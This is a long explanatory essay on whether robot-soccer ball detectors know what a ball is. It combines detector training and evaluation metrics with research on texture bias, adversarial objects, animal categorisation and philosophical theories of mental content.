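# Does a Robot That Can Detect Balls Know What a Ball Is?

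## Ball detectors and the meanings of "knowing what a ball is"

An object detector is a computer program that marks where certain kinds of things appear in a picture. Given a photograph of a football match, a ball detector draws a rectangle around each ball it finds and gives it a confidence score, a number that ranks the finds from most to least convincing. Farms, factories, carmakers and robots all use detectors. Almost all current detectors learn from examples, so nobody has to write down what balls look like.

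Even if a detector finds balls very well, that doesn't settle whether it knows what a ball is. The answer depends partly on what the program has learned and partly on the meaning of "knowing what a ball is", which covers several quite different accomplishments. Some of these raise questions that philosophers debated long before ball detectors existed, such as what makes an inner state stand for something and what it takes to have a concept.

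Some of the best public descriptions of ball detectors come from RoboCup, an international competition in which autonomous robots play soccer. The robots must find the ball to play, so teams take detection seriously and publish their methods.

### How a detector learns

Someone first has to collect pictures and mark the balls in them. For *Self-supervised Feature Extraction for Enhanced Ball Detection on Soccer Robots* (2025), Lin, Affinita and colleagues took every twentieth frame from video recorded by their small humanoid robots. They ran an existing general-purpose detector over about 14,000 of these images to get rough boxes, then corrected the boxes by hand. In the finished program, "ball" will therefore mean, at best, whatever the people correcting the boxes counted as a ball.

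Training comes next. The detector is a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns pixel values into an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Lin and colleagues' network has roughly 415,000 of them, which is tiny by current standards, and its output consists of a position, a radius and a class. At the start the weights are random, or come from a network that learned some other task, and the guesses are poor. A formula called the loss, *L*, condenses the gap between guess and label into one number. The training program then works out, for each weight *w*, which way a small change would lower the loss, and nudges the weight that way:

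*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small step size. That is the whole of "learning" here: guess, measure the error, adjust, repeat. It need not take long. A ball detector in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Autonomous Mobile Robots Using 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) trained on about 1,000 images in batches of 16, going through the set ten times, which comes to some 630 rounds of correction.

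The weights stay fixed while the detector is in use. A typical detector proposes boxes all over the picture, most of them with scores near zero, and often several overlapping boxes for a single ball. The traditional way to remove these duplicates is to keep the highest-scoring box, delete others that overlap it heavily, and repeat. Newer designs learn to produce one box per object; *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), which describes a current family of detectors, reports results for both approaches. Finally, the program discards every box that scores below a threshold the engineers choose.

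A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the box contains a ball, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that boxes with that score are right 80% of the time. For that reason, *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a mobile robot with cameras, explicitly does not treat its detector's scores as calibrated probabilities.

### How engineers score a detector

To count hits and misses, an evaluator has to decide when a detector's box is in the right place. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detector's box and the human's box divided by the total area they cover together.

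If a detector draws a 10 by 10 pixel box 2 pixels too far right and 2 pixels too low, it shares an 8 by 8 square, or 64 pixels, with the correct box of the same size. Together the boxes cover 100 + 100 − 64 = 136 pixels, so the IoU is 64/136, or about 0.47. The usual threshold is 0.5, which Open Images, a large public collection of labelled pictures, adopted from an older benchmark called PASCAL VOC. The detector's box therefore counts as a miss, although anyone looking at it would say that the detector had found the ball. The same 2-pixel shifts with 100 by 100 pixel boxes give an IoU of 0.92, so small, distant balls are hard to score well on partly because of how IoU is calculated.

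The evaluator then pairs boxes with labels. In the procedure that *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) describes, the most confident boxes go first, and each labelled object can pair with only one box. A box with a partner is a true positive (TP). A box without one is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object that no box claimed is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

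- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the detector's boxes that are right;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the real objects that it found.

The robot ARTEMIS won the adult-sized humanoid class at RoboCup 2024. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of its detector on 350 pictures from awkward viewpoints on the official field. For balls, precision was 0.858 and recall was 0.900. This means that for every 100 balls in the pictures, the detector found 90 and drew about 15 boxes that matched no ball. It did far worse at detecting other robots, with a precision of 0.349 and a recall of 0.368.

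Both figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it keeps more boxes, which typically raises recall at the expense of precision, according to *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025). Evaluators therefore also vary the threshold, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve as average precision. ARTEMIS scored 0.946 for balls at the 0.5 overlap cutoff, but 0.716 when Wang and colleagues averaged over cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95. It nearly always finds the ball but locates its edges less accurately. Detecting a ball on a green field is fairly easy compared with COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with many kinds of object. The strongest detector in the *YOLO26* (2026) comparison reached 78.2% on COCO at the 0.5 cutoff and 59.9% on the stricter average.

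All these numbers measure how well the program's boxes agree with people's boxes on a particular set of pictures. They don't show how the program reaches that agreement. It may use a shortcut, meaning a feature that happens to go with balls in the training pictures but has little to do with being a ball. The numbers are also a weak guide to how the program will do on different pictures. *A Modular Object Detection System for Humanoid Robots Using YOLO* (2025) reports high recall for one group of models and interprets it as a probable sign of overfitting, in which models succeed with targets from training but fail to carry that success over to new data.

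### What there is to know about a ball

The checks engineers add to a detector are a decent first list of what it lacks. Wang and colleagues wrote three by hand to test their network's boxes. The area around the supposed ball must contain plenty of green, since balls lie on turf, the object's dimensions must suit a soccer ball, and it must be no more than 0.3 metres off the ground, because the engineers assumed that the ball would be on the floor. These are facts about balls in a robot soccer match, and they are narrow even there, since a ball bouncing at knee height would fail the third check.

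A component separate from the detector tracks the ball's motion. When the ball disappears behind an opponent, the detector returns no box, so ARTEMIS uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a running prediction with noisy measurements, to keep estimating the ball's position and velocity while the camera cannot see it. B-Human, a German team that won several competitions in 2026, divides the work similarly. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that finds the ball and a separate component that maintains several hypotheses about it, some with the ball at rest and some with it rolling. The network's output contains nothing about rolling. A friction model, which has no access to what balls look like, predicts where a rolling ball will go and where it should stop.

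So there is a ball's look, there is its behaviour, and there is a third thing that neither component touches, which is what balls are for. People make most balls to throw, kick, hit or roll in play. Usually the three go together and nobody needs to ask which one makes the thing a ball. They come apart in cases like these:

| Object | Looks round | Moves like a football | Purpose is play |
|---|---|---|---|
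| Rugby ball | only end-on | rolls and bounces erratically | yes |
| Flat football | more or less | hardly | yes |
| Orange | yes | rolls, barely bounces | no |
| Disc with a football painted on it | from the front | no | no |
| Cannonball | yes | rolls, barely bounces | no |

English speakers call a rugby ball, a flat football and a cannonball balls. Defining a ball by its use in games covers the first two but not the cannonball. Defining it by roundness covers the cannonball, but excludes the rugby ball and includes oranges. There may be no simple rule that gets all these cases right, and people manage well without one. They can still say what is odd about each case, for example that the flat football needs air, or that an orange would do for a kickabout but not for long.

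A detector learns about these cases only from how its training images are labelled. If the labellers boxed flat balls, it learns to box flat balls. If the images included no cannonballs, its behaviour on cannonballs depends on how its weights happen to respond to dark round shapes. The disc is the hardest of the five cases, because a photograph taken from straight in front may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a ball. A human labeller could box it too, and the evaluation would then count the detector's mistake as a success.

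### Three readings of the phrase

At least three claims can hide behind "it knows what a ball is".

In the weakest sense, a robot knows what a ball is if it can recognise balls, responding reliably in one way to balls and in another to everything else. Precision and recall measure this, but only on the test pictures. A good detector meets this standard, and the main question left is how much "everything else" includes.

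A stronger claim is that the robot has the concept of a ball. A concept here is a mental representation or ability that lets a thinker think about a kind of thing as well as react to it. Someone with the concept can wonder whether there is a ball in the cupboard, or plan to buy one. If they take an object by the goalpost for a ball and are then told it is a flat painted disc, they can withdraw that judgement and whatever they had concluded from it. A detector that draws a box around the disc has made no comparable judgement that it could withdraw. It may give a lower score when the camera moves round to the side, but it is then responding to a new image, not revising its earlier response. Philosophers disagree about how much of this a thinker must be able to do to have a concept, and about whether very reliable recognition might be enough for a simple one.

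The remaining claim concerns physical knowledge, which is information about how balls behave that can guide prediction and action. It includes how balls roll and bounce, what they weigh, and the fact that a ball hidden behind a robot is still there. A system can have a little of this knowledge without being able to recognise a ball, as B-Human's friction model does, or recognise balls without having any of it, as the standard detector does.

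The robot as a whole might also know what a ball is. It detects, tracks, predicts and kicks, so it recognises balls and has some physical knowledge of them, even though no single component has both. It is much less clear whether parts that only pass coordinates to one another add up to a concept. In the system from *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the program that moves the legs never receives the image. Its only information about the ball is a position and a yes-or-no flag for whether the detector currently detects one, and the position is set to zero when the flag is "no".

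### Knowing what something is, for a purpose

Perhaps "knowing what a ball is" has no fixed standard. The philosophers Steven Boër and William Lycan defended a similar view about "knowing who" in the 1980s. On their view, as summarised in *What Mary Did Yesterday* (Brogaard, 2009), what counts as knowing who someone is depends on the interests and purposes of the person ascribing the knowledge. For example, Lois Lane knows who Clark Kent is in a conversation about the office, but not in one about Superman.

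Aloni and Jacinto's *Knowing who* describes a card game in which two aces lie face down in front of John. He wins ten euros if he picks the ace of spades and loses ten if he picks the ace of hearts, but he cannot tell which is which. John knows which card is the winning card in the sense that he understands the rules and can name the ace of spades. He does not know in the sense he needs to win, because he cannot tell whether that card is on the left or the right. His information is the same in both cases, but the answer changes depending on whether the question calls for identifying the cards by suit or by position.

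Boër and Lycan were writing about persons, but their idea extends naturally to kinds of thing. For someone who wants a machine to gather up the balls after training, a detector that picks them out on grass with a recall of 0.90 knows what a ball is well enough. Someone choosing a goalkeeper's assistant cares about how a ball flies and bounces. A visitor from a culture without ball games who asks "what is a ball?" wants to hear about play, which even a perfect set of bounding boxes would not explain.

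Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, argues that knowledge is relative to a question, and so to the alternatives being considered. Almost anybody can know whether the bird in the garden is a goldfinch or a raven, but it may take an expert to know whether it is a goldfinch or a canary, even though the true answer to both questions is that it is a goldfinch. The same distinction applies to detectors. Wang and colleagues' network learned balls alongside goalposts, robots and three kinds of line crossing. Its scores are evidence that it can tell a ball from a goalpost, but nobody has reported testing whether it can tell a ball from an orange. Brogaard is unconvinced by the theory behind the bird example and thinks that the harder question merely prompts us to demand more of the knower. Even so, anyone interpreting a detector's precision figure needs to know which other objects it had to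 distinguish from balls.

David Braun doesn't accept that purpose matters. He holds that answering a question only requires giving information about its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with the question of who Hong Oak Yun is. "A person who is over three inches tall" counts as an answer, though a useless one, and anyone who knows such a truth about her knows who she is. By that standard, knowing any such truth about balls would be enough to know what a ball is, and the differences between the ball collector and the visitor would concern only which answers are helpful.

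A detector might still not know what a ball is. Braun, like Boër and Lycan, holds that the knower has to know some truth, and it is an open question whether a network that outputs a box and a score knows any truths. We can use purpose to determine how much a knower needs to know about balls, but not to determine whether the detector is a knower.

### Brooks and the Frisbee

In everyday life, people seldom separate these readings, because with other people they usually don't need to. When we see someone do one thing well, we constantly infer that they can do related things. Roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, based a well-known warning on this habit in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If a stranger gives sensible directions, we assume she can also explain how to pay on the bus.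 If someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they could also tell us what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether it is edible, whether a three-month-old could play, and whether today's weather suits the game.

Programs in 2017 could produce that caption, but according to Brooks they had "no chance of answering those questions". They could only label more images, and had no knowledge that people have ages or that parks are usually outdoors. Brooks describes people mistakenly crediting a machine with the broader competence that a human would have if they performed the same task. He does not explain why inferring competence from performance works for humans. Presumably it works because people spend years among other people, parks and thrown objects before they learn to caption photographs of Frisbee. The captioning program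 learned by error correction on labelled pictures, without any of that experience.

The argument's description of machines has dated more than its claim about evidence. The description fits the image labellers of its day, but current multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, can answer questions like the ones on Brooks's list. Some of the shortcomings on an earlier list have also been overcome. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, complained that a program which labels a picture "baby with a stuffed toy" does not know where in the picture the baby is, and is useless for telling a robot where to reach. Object detectors do locate things. ARTEMIS combines its detector's boxes with depth-camera readings to work out where the ball lies on the field, and it scored 42 goals in a test of 50 autonomous shots from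 various spots.

None of this makes the inference valid. Passing one of Brooks's tests is a reason to credit a machine with what the test measured, but any other abilities have to be checked case by case. Brooks later made this point the first of *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: when a system performs a task, observers immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and their estimate is usually far too high.

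The argument shows that good labelling is weak evidence of wider competence in a machine, but it doesn't show that the competence is absent. Brooks had a further reason to doubt the competence of the 2017 labellers, because they had no way to give an answer at all. But a labeller could have some of the relevant information without being able to answer a question. Its weights might well encode something about the shape of a Frisbee.

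Brooks's list also doesn't separate the questions that matter from those that don't. Many people know what a Frisbee is without knowing how far it flies, but someone who sincerely asked whether to boil or fry one would seem not to know what it is. Some of the questions test physical knowledge. Others, like the one about the three-month-old, test whether someone can connect the idea of a Frisbee with ideas about infants and games, which is closer to having the concept. A ball detector can't answer any of them, and we can't say which of those failures count against it without an account of what having a concept requires.

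## What a detector learns to tell apart

In the least demanding sense, knowing what a ball is means being able to recognize one, and a detector with good precision and recall seems to do that. But we can't tell from those scores which rule the detector follows, because many rules could give the same answers on the test pictures.

### Several rules with the same score

Imagine a pitch where the ball is always orange and nothing else is orange or round. A program could find the ball by its colour, by its shape, or by both together. On pictures from that pitch, each of these rules gives perfect results, and so would a rule that somehow picked out all balls and nothing else. Only other objects separate them:

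| Rule | Orange ball | Blue goal | White football | Ripe orange | Orange bib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Round | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Orange and round | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Ball | yes | no | yes | no | no |

Photographs of the last three objects are enough to tell the four rules apart, while ten thousand more pictures of matches wouldn't help. Evaluators usually test a detector on pictures held back from training, which exposes a program that has only memorised its training set. But if those pictures come from the same pitch, the ball is orange in them too, so the test can't show which rule the detector learned.

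Nothing in the training procedure favours the "ball" rule. A rule based on colour lowers the loss just as far, and if colour is easier to compute from pixels, the small adjustments to the weights will probably arrive at it first. Real networks combine many weak cues instead of following a single rule. This makes it harder to say what a network has learned, but training still doesn't favour a combination that tracks balls over one that tracks something else and lowers the loss just as far.

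### Ripe oranges and a bald head

RoboCup once had a league for Sony's four-legged AIBO robots, which played on green felt under standardised lighting. In *OBOC*, Mendoza, Johnston and colleagues describe an attempt to give such a robot explicit definitions of the things on the pitch. They explain that the robots usually identified the ball as a large round area of orange. They write that no team in the league could have distinguished the ball from a ripe orange, because the software measured nothing that differed between the two. The robots did sometimes mistake stray orange objects in the background for balls.

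In this case engineers sensibly chose the shortcut, because oranges don't normally turn up on a robot soccer pitch. Mendoza and colleagues suggest using context as a remedy, since a round orange thing is probably an orange in a fruit bowl and a ball on a pitch. This should improve the robot's guesses, but it relies on where things usually are. If someone rolled an orange onto the pitch, context would make the robot more likely to mistake it for a ball.

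In autumn 2020, when Covid rules kept fans out of Scottish football grounds, Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match against Ayr United through an unmanned camera whose software was supposed to follow the light-coloured ball. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, the camera kept panning to a linesman whose bald head shone in the sun, and viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal. One fan complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, and the league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". The manufacturer, Pixellot, told STV News that it was working on a fix.

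The incident shows only that a linesman's sunlit bald head had enough of the features the software used to detect a ball. Those may have been brightness, roundness, size or some mixture, and the footage alone can't show which. This is a narrower conclusion than that of Inverse, a technology site, which wrote that the camera "does not know what a ball is" and knows only what one is supposed to look like. Pixellot could add bald heads to its training pictures, and the camera might then ignore linesmen but follow a balloon.

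### Texture against shape

To find out which property a program uses, experimenters have to separate properties that normally go together. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with an algorithm that repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, including cat, bottle and car. Human participants saw a picture for 300 milliseconds, then visual noise to cut short further processing, and had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons.

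Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition at the time, classified the same pictures. All had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They were classifiers, which label the whole picture instead of drawing boxes around objects.

Excluding answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. All four networks had correctly classified every ordinary picture used to make the mixtures, so their accuracy on those pictures did not reveal this difference.

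Geirhos and colleagues also showed why a network could do well by relying on texture. They tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of a picture. Its five best guesses included the right class for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. When they trained and tested the same network on these pictures, its five best guesses included the right class only 10.0% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time when tested on images like the cat-and-elephant one, so changing the training pictures had changed which property the same design learned to use.

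Training the network on both original and repainted pictures also improved detection. A detector built on it reached an average precision of 75.1% on PASCAL VOC, compared with 70.7% for one built on the standard network.

The well-known texture result may be partly an artefact. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the repainting carried over colours and bits of outline along with the texture, and covered the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them more likely to judge by shape.

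Burgert and colleagues suppressed one property at a time, rather than setting properties against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture and converted pictures to greyscale to remove colour. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into tiles and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the intact pictures. CLIP is a network that learned from images paired with text.

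| | Texture weakened | Colour removed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training still performs tolerably without texture, but very poorly without small shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that Geirhos and colleagues' pictures made this look like a preference for texture. The two papers do disagree, but less than their titles suggest, because in both experiments the older networks depended on small-scale detail much more than people did.

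The newer results are much closer to the human ones. Better training alone more than doubled how much accuracy ResNet-50 retained under the finer shuffle, and CLIP nearly matched people in every column. However, only twenty people took part, and shuffling leaves hard edges between tiles that may themselves disturb a network. Two viewers can also lose the same amount of accuracy while using different methods. Still, the elephant-skinned cat result describes older networks rather than computer vision in general. Researchers are still looking for ways to build in a preference for shape, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

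Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture. A detector trained on footage of one league's matches will likewise use whatever separates balls from everything else in that footage.

### A baseball classified as espresso

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) ran a harsher test in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designing objects, including balls, to fool a particular classifier. The method resembles training, except that the classifier's weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the colours on the object's surface, step by step, to raise the score of a wrong class.

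Earlier attacks of this kind often stopped working when the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues therefore optimised over many views at once, looking for the surface colouring *x′* that maximises

E[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ]

Here *x* is the original colouring and *t* is a random combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting. *P* is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class *y*, and *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original. *λ* sets how heavily the program penalises visible changes, and E is the average over views.

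Researchers 3D-printed a baseball with colours optimised to make an image classifier label it "espresso", a class they had picked at random, and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the ball espresso in 59 photographs, a baseball in 10, and something else in 31. It labelled a printed turtle, coloured to be mistaken for a rifle, as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It identified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In a larger simulated test with ten objects, including a baseball and an orange, the classifier gave the altered versions the intended wrong label in 83.4% of views on average.

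The altered baseball has the same shape as the unaltered one, and its colouring makes no difference to how it rolls. The classifier's output therefore depended heavily on colouring, which matters very little to whether an object is a baseball. We can't tell from the experiment how often a classifier would fail in ordinary use, because creating the pattern requires access to the classifier's internal calculations, and a baseball is very unlikely to acquire such a pattern by accident.

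### Suitcases, umbrellas and use

People classify many objects partly by what they are for. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (Lake and Murphy, 2020) looks for signs of this in two image-recognition programs. One, which writes captions, was trained on about 1,600 scenes with suitcases and 2,750 with umbrellas, each with five captions written by people. It described new scenes of the same sort well. But it described a blue car with its bonnet open as a car with a "suitcase on top of it", and a dresser with open drawers as luggage.

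For umbrellas, Lake and Murphy used photographs of frogs and other animals sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers. ResNet-50, which had identified the umbrella in all their ordinary umbrella pictures, ranked its 1,000 labels by how well they fitted each photograph. The median rank of "umbrella" was 181st and its highest was 42nd. For some pictures, it ranked below labels such as "stove" and "volcano". The captioning program used the word "umbrella" for one of the pictures.

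One fair objection is that a leaf isn't an umbrella, and a careful person might not call it one. Lake and Murphy reply that the network only had to pick the labels that fit best, and "umbrella" fits a sheltering frog better than "volcano" does. That seems right, but the test then measures whether the program connects an umbrella's look with its use, rather than whether it recognises umbrellas. The equivalent test for balls would use a bundle of rags tied with string, which children can kick around but a detector trained on match footage may well miss.

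Lake and Murphy contrast these programs with children, citing an experiment by Kemler Nelson (1995) in which children learned names for unfamiliar artefacts. The children later did not use a name for an object that looked similar but lacked a part essential to the artefact's function. Lake and Murphy call their tests informal, and both programs were built on designs from the mid-2010s, so the results are weak evidence about current multimodal models. They do show that the same program can include things that only look right and leave out things that would serve the purpose.

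### Pigeons and toddlers

Animals that learn from rewarded examples raise the same difficulty. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at pictures that contained people, but not for pecking at other pictures. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) wrote that the birds learned to tell them apart "rapidly and well". Pigeons have since learned to distinguish cubist from impressionist paintings and benign from malignant breast tissue, according to the review *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, every pigeon learned to sort videos of heart scans, though the quickest needed 42 daily sessions.

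Nobody supposes that a pigeon that sorts tissue slides knows what cancer is. Sorting pictures of people is the same kind of evidence, though it is more tempting to conclude that the pigeon knows what a person is, because pigeons interact with people. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, which reports an experiment with monkeys, notes that members of such categories look very much alike, so an animal may be able to sort them without any abstraction.

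Pigeons, like networks, benefit from more varied examples. *Mechanisms of object recognition* reports that birds trained with more objects per category learn more slowly but do better on new images, probably because each added example eliminates some of the rules that fitted the earlier ones.

In a recent experiment reported in *Focused and distributed*, six pigeons learned to sort patterns of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the right category. Of the other four, three indicated the same category and one indicated the wrong one. A bird could get every answer right by attending to the one reliable circle or by going with the majority of the five. The birds differed in how they spread their attention, so two birds with the same score may have learned different things.

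Toddlers make mistakes that look even more like the AIBO's. A child who has just learned "ball" may use it for an apple, a balloon or the moon, which developmental psychologists call overextension. Perhaps the child's category is "round things". Lake and Murphy describe a similar case in which a child counts goats as cows until a parent says "No, that's not a cow, it's a goat", and the new word prompts the child to notice the beard and the longer head. Or perhaps the child can tell the moon from a ball but has no word for it, so uses the nearest one. Since the child would say "ball" in either case, it would help to put an apple and a ball on the floor and ask for the ball. If the child picks up the ball every time, the mistake was in the choice of word.

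### Comparing mistakes fairly

The gap between what a child says and what a child can tell apart is an example of the difference between performance, which is what a system does when someone tests it, and competence, which is what it knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines often overlook this difference. For example, babies' clumsiness hides what they know about falling. They drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

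Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or fit the task to each. The second is directly relevant to the strange labels, because a classifier has to choose from a fixed list and cannot say that a picture shows nothing in particular. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) put people in a similar position. They showed 200 people 48 odd patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. Each pattern came with the network's label and a random alternative, and people had to say which label the machine had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

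Zhou and Firestone repeated the test with 106 objects altered by Athalye and colleagues' method, including baseballs and oranges, and 83% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people can distinguish resembling something from appearing to be it. For example, people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a classifier can express both judgments only with the label "dog".

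Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) dispute that human and machine responses are so similar. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, they reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the choice of images, and no agreement for some well-known methods of making adversarial images. Being forced to choose a label probably explains some of the odd answers, but not all of them.

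Having to choose a label even when none fits can explain some of a classifier's mistakes. It explains less of a ball detector's mistakes, because a detector can return no box and so doesn't have to draw a confident one around an orange. The camera in Inverness is an intermediate case, since it always had to point somewhere but didn't have to point at the linesman.

People make mistakes too. Mendoza and colleagues argue that no robot's object recognition will ever be perfect, and they note that people are subject to optical illusions and can miss large changes in a scene. A spectator at the far end of a stadium might briefly mistake a shining head for the ball. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation".

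Some differences remain even under fair conditions. Firestone's example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine CNNs performed at or near chance on such problems. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Neither human limitations nor forced labels explain that difference. Still, the result was about particular networks, and *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) disputes the earlier suggestion that visual reasoning tasks require a network with feedback connections. The same caution now applies to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

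### What a mistake is evidence of

When a detector makes a mistake, we can eliminate every rule that would have given the right answer. If an AIBO treats an orange as the ball, its software isn't picking out only balls, but we can't tell whether it goes by colour, shape or both. We would also need to know what it does with a white football and an orange bib. Correct answers are just as informative when the rival rules would give different answers, so we can learn more about a detector from a few dozen well-chosen pictures than from a large test set.

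Inferring missing knowledge from mistakes is harder. Someone who knows exactly what a ball is could still mistake a painted disc photographed from the front for a ball. The printed baseball is different, because the photographs recorded its shape and the classifier still labeled it "espresso". But that doesn't prove that the network had no information about shape. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier studies that found shape information in the deeper layers of CNNs, although the networks did not consistently use it when choosing a label.

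Repeated mistakes deserve more weight than isolated ones. A spectator who mistakes the linesman's head for the ball will normally notice the ears or the flag within a second or two, and won't keep making the mistake. The camera made it repeatedly. Some part of the system failed to use plentiful evidence, although the fault could lie in the part that steers the camera as much as in the part that finds the ball.

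A robot that makes no mistakes has not necessarily learned to tell balls from other things. An AIBO could play a whole season without an error by following large round orange patches, as long as there were no oranges on the pitch. Whether chasing an orange would be a mistake depends on what the robot's signal stands for. If the signal means only "large round orange patch", a robot that chases an orange has made no mistake in recognition.

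## What makes the signal stand for balls

When a ball detector draws a box around an orange, an evaluator counts a false positive, assuming that the box means "ball". But if the box means "ball or orange", the detector is correct. The pixels and weights are the same under both interpretations, so something else must determine which interpretation is right.

A signal's content is what it stands for, and this determines when the signal is correct. On the simplest theory, a signal stands for whatever causes it. Balls cause the detector's signal, but so do oranges, so it stands for both. Each apparent mistake adds another item to the signal's meaning, so the detector can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the theory turns "ball" into a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or". The name goes back to Jerry Fodor's work in the 1980s.

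It is also unclear which link in the causal chain the signal stands for. Light bounces off the ball, a camera turns the light into pixel values, and the pixel values set off the signal. Landau and Keren raise both difficulties for current machine-learning models in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). Their example is brain activity that dogs normally trigger but a horse might trigger in bad light. The activity could stand for dogs, for dogs under ideal conditions, or for a pattern of light on the retina.

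### The frog and the fly

Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. Around a pond, that is usually an insect, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet flicked past it. Some state of its visual system triggers the snap, and that state could stand for at least three things. If it stands for flies, the frog is wrong about the pellet and also about an edible beetle. If it stands for frog food, the frog is wrong only about the pellet. If it stands for small, dark, moving things, the frog is right every time, including about the pellet.

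The people in this debate disagree about which of the frog's snaps are mistakes, even if they agree about what makes it snap. More experiments on what makes it snap won't settle that disagreement. The same is true of a ball detector, because even with a complete list of the pictures that make it draw a box, we couldn't work out from the list alone which boxes are wrong.

### Information about balls

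Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from the idea that signals carry information. A signal *R* indicates a state of affairs *C* if, given certain background conditions,

*P*(*C* | *R*) = 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats Dretske's doorbell example. In a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them, a ring no longer indicates that.

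By this standard, ARTEMIS's ball signal doesn't indicate balls, since its precision, which measures this probability on the test pictures, was below 1. If we tightened the background conditions until the probability reached 1, for example by excluding odd camera angles and stray round objects, the signal could never be wrong under those conditions, and we would still need a reason to call it wrong outside them.

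Dretske argued that a signal gets its content during a learning period. A teacher trains the learner to respond to dogs and not to foxes, and once training is over, any response to a fox is a mistake. Fodor objected that nobody can say when learning stops. His objection is fair for children but weak for a detector, whose weights stop changing on a known date.

His other objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also sets out, is harder to answer. A learner might see its first fox just after training ends and respond as if to a dog. It would have responded the same way to a fox just before training ended, so we could equally well say it had learned "dog or fox". If we insist that the teacher was teaching "dog", we are explaining the learner's content by the content of the teacher's thoughts, and the theory was supposed to explain content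 without assuming any.

The objection also applies to detectors. If the last batch of training pictures had included an orange, the network would have put a box around it. The training program would have counted that box as an error only if the labellers had left the orange unboxed, which they would have done because of what they mean by "ball".

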